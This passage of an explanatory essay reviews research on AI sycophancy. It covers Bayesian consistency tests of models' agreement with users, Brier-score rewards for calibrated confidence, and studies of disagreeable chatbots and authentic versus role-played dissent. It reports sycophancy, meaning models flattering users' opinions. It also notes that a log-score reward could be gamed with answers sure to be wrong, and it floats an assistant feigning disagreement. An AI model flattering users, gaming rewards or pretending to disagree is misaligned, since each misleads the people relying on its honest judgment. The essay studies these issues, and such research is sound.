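Some questions have no agreed answer to calibrate against. For such questions, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence.

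The researchers compare the model's actual answer in three situations: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The third party serves as a control, because any outside opinion may be evidence. Sycophancy is the extra movement when the same opinion comes from the user:

extra movement = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third party's opinion.

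On questions about morality, cultural norms and how conversations would end, this measure was positive for all six models in the main comparison, ranging from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for a very small Llama model. With natural logarithms, 1.16 would move a model from 50% to 76%. The control is imperfect because a user describing their own situation may deserve more weight than a stranger.

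Sycophancy usually made a model's answer worse when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, but pressure from the user often pushed a model that had underreacted closer to the Bayesian answer by accident. These effects partly cancel, so a developer who looked only at the average error could miss the sycophancy.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama to give answers consistent with Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning on its most consistent answers cut the extra movement towards users from 1.16 to 0.12. But movement towards third parties rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total influence of an opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question instead of one, the total influence rose from 0.51 to 0.77. After training, the model had mostly stopped favouring users' opinions over third parties',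 but it was not much harder to sway.

A deeper problem for calibrated agreement is that the researchers calculate the Bayesian answer only from the other evidence, so any weight the model gives the user's opinion counts as an error. This makes sense if the user knows nothing beyond that evidence, but the target would be the same whether the user is right 98% of the time or guessing.

The most direct evidence that calibration can be trained comes from work on models' confidence in their own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, the method mentioned earlier that rewards both a model's answer and its stated confidence q:

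reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating the true probability p that its answer is right, and its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right.

If the researchers had added the logarithmic score instead, the model could have scored higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong. Such an answer, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19.

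The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

| Reward | Right answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

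Training with the Brier score greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also gave the model some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the model trained on correctness alone lacked. The improvement only partly carried over to other sets of questions, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

A developer could apply the same idea to agreement. The assistant would state a probability c that the user is right, or a judge would infer c from its wording. The reward would be −(c − y)², where y is now 1 if the user is right and 0 otherwise. This wouldn't encourage the assistant to dispute correct claims or endorse false ones. A model that always stated the average rate at which users are right would score worse than one that could distinguish users who are right from those who are wrong.

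Nobody appears to have published a test of this reward. The closest experiments reward the model for confidence in its own answers, for consistency with its own probabilities, or for following fixed examples of when to resist and when to update. A proper test would need users of varying reliability, including some who know things that the model doesn't. It would also have to check that the model still accepts good evidence, since the tendency to yield to users and the tendency to update on evidence are linked inside current models.

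### Whether users need more opposition

A calibrated assistant would agree most of the time with users who are usually right. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that people benefit from more opposition than that. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth writes that dissent leads people to look for more information and consider more alternatives even when the dissenter is wrong. If dissent from an AI has the same effect, a perfectly calibrated assistant could still leave its users thinking less carefully than a more argumentative one would.

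Short conversations with disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain in three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), while validating chatbots had the opposite effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the experiments, which involved 3,285 people and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to validate people's views and others to question those views and open people up to alternatives, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

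Participants' reduced certainty supports the case for opposition only if they were overconfident to begin with. The experiments measured political attitudes, which can't be marked right or wrong, and unfounded doubts would also have made people less certain. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while participants' enjoyment came from validation. An assistant might therefore be able to stay warm and still present both sides.

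Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a milder kind of opposition. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" set told it to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, stay respectful, and avoid contradicting people for its own sake. On a benchmark where simulated users repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers right, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

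Real users liked the objective version less than the ordinary model. In discussions of three policy questions with 200 people, it scored 3.7 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the ordinary model. People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every version. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one, although the evidence for a difference between versions was weaker after correction for multiple tests. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails from the assistants, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

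These results suggest that more opposition doesn't reliably help, at least in short and fairly easy tasks. They also show why a reward based on user ratings would discourage calibrated agreement. But the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement. Comparing an assistant that flatters users with one that challenges them has a similar weakness, because either one could be responsible for the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore uses a neutral assistant as the comparison.

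### Real and role-played dissent

Nemeth's own experiments suggest that the source of a challenge matters as much as its content. In one experiment, each participant used a computer to discuss compensation for an injury with what appeared to be three other people, whose messages the experimenters had scripted. One of these supposed members made the same arguments for a much larger payment in every case, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenters had asked for a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view. Participants who faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original position.

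Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one assigned to argue a position that everyone knew they held. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem than any of the three did. Nemeth suggests that a role-player doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter, and that people see little point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part.

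An AI told to oppose the user is also playing a part, so its arguments might just make people defend what they already think. Recent experiments with AI in group discussions are somewhat more encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, an AI that didn't know the right answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

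All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI help and 32.6% of those without. When the AI addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 facts instead of 1.7. The AI's challenges might have contributed, but the researchers didn't test them separately from its summaries and prompts, which could explain the entire gain. Asking "have you considered candidate B?" at the right time also differs from claiming that the group is wrong.

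Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. When an AI periodically offered its own counterarguments, mostly as questions, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior member could also privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study did not measure whether the groups made better decisions.

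Too much challenge may also be tiring. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less alone when an AI devil's advocate disagreed with the group, but another thought the disagreement wasn't worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge helps groups while excessive challenge overloads them.

### Challenge on request and challenge as a verdict

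An assistant whose agreement is calibrated can still raise any objection, as long as it presents its own judgment accurately. It can tell the programmer that the function is 95% likely to be safe and then describe the best reason for doubt. A user can also ask it for the strongest case against a plan. In either case, the user can judge the objections on their merits without taking them as a sign that the assistant disagrees.

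If the assistant presents the same objections as its own view, the user has reason to treat the disagreement as evidence too. In the earlier example, a disagreement lowered a programmer's confidence from 90% to 69%, and it would do so even if the assistant thought the function was safe.

Nemeth's results imply that honesty may make an assistant's objections less useful, because people may think less about a challenge they know is role-played than about one they believe is sincere. An assistant that agrees with a user could provide the full benefit of sincere dissent only by pretending to disagree. A developer could measure this loss by adapting Nemeth's method. Two groups would read the same objections from an assistant, one believing that the assistant disagreed with them and the other knowing that it was arguing the other side on request. If the questions had known answers, the developer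 could compare how much each group's accuracy improved.
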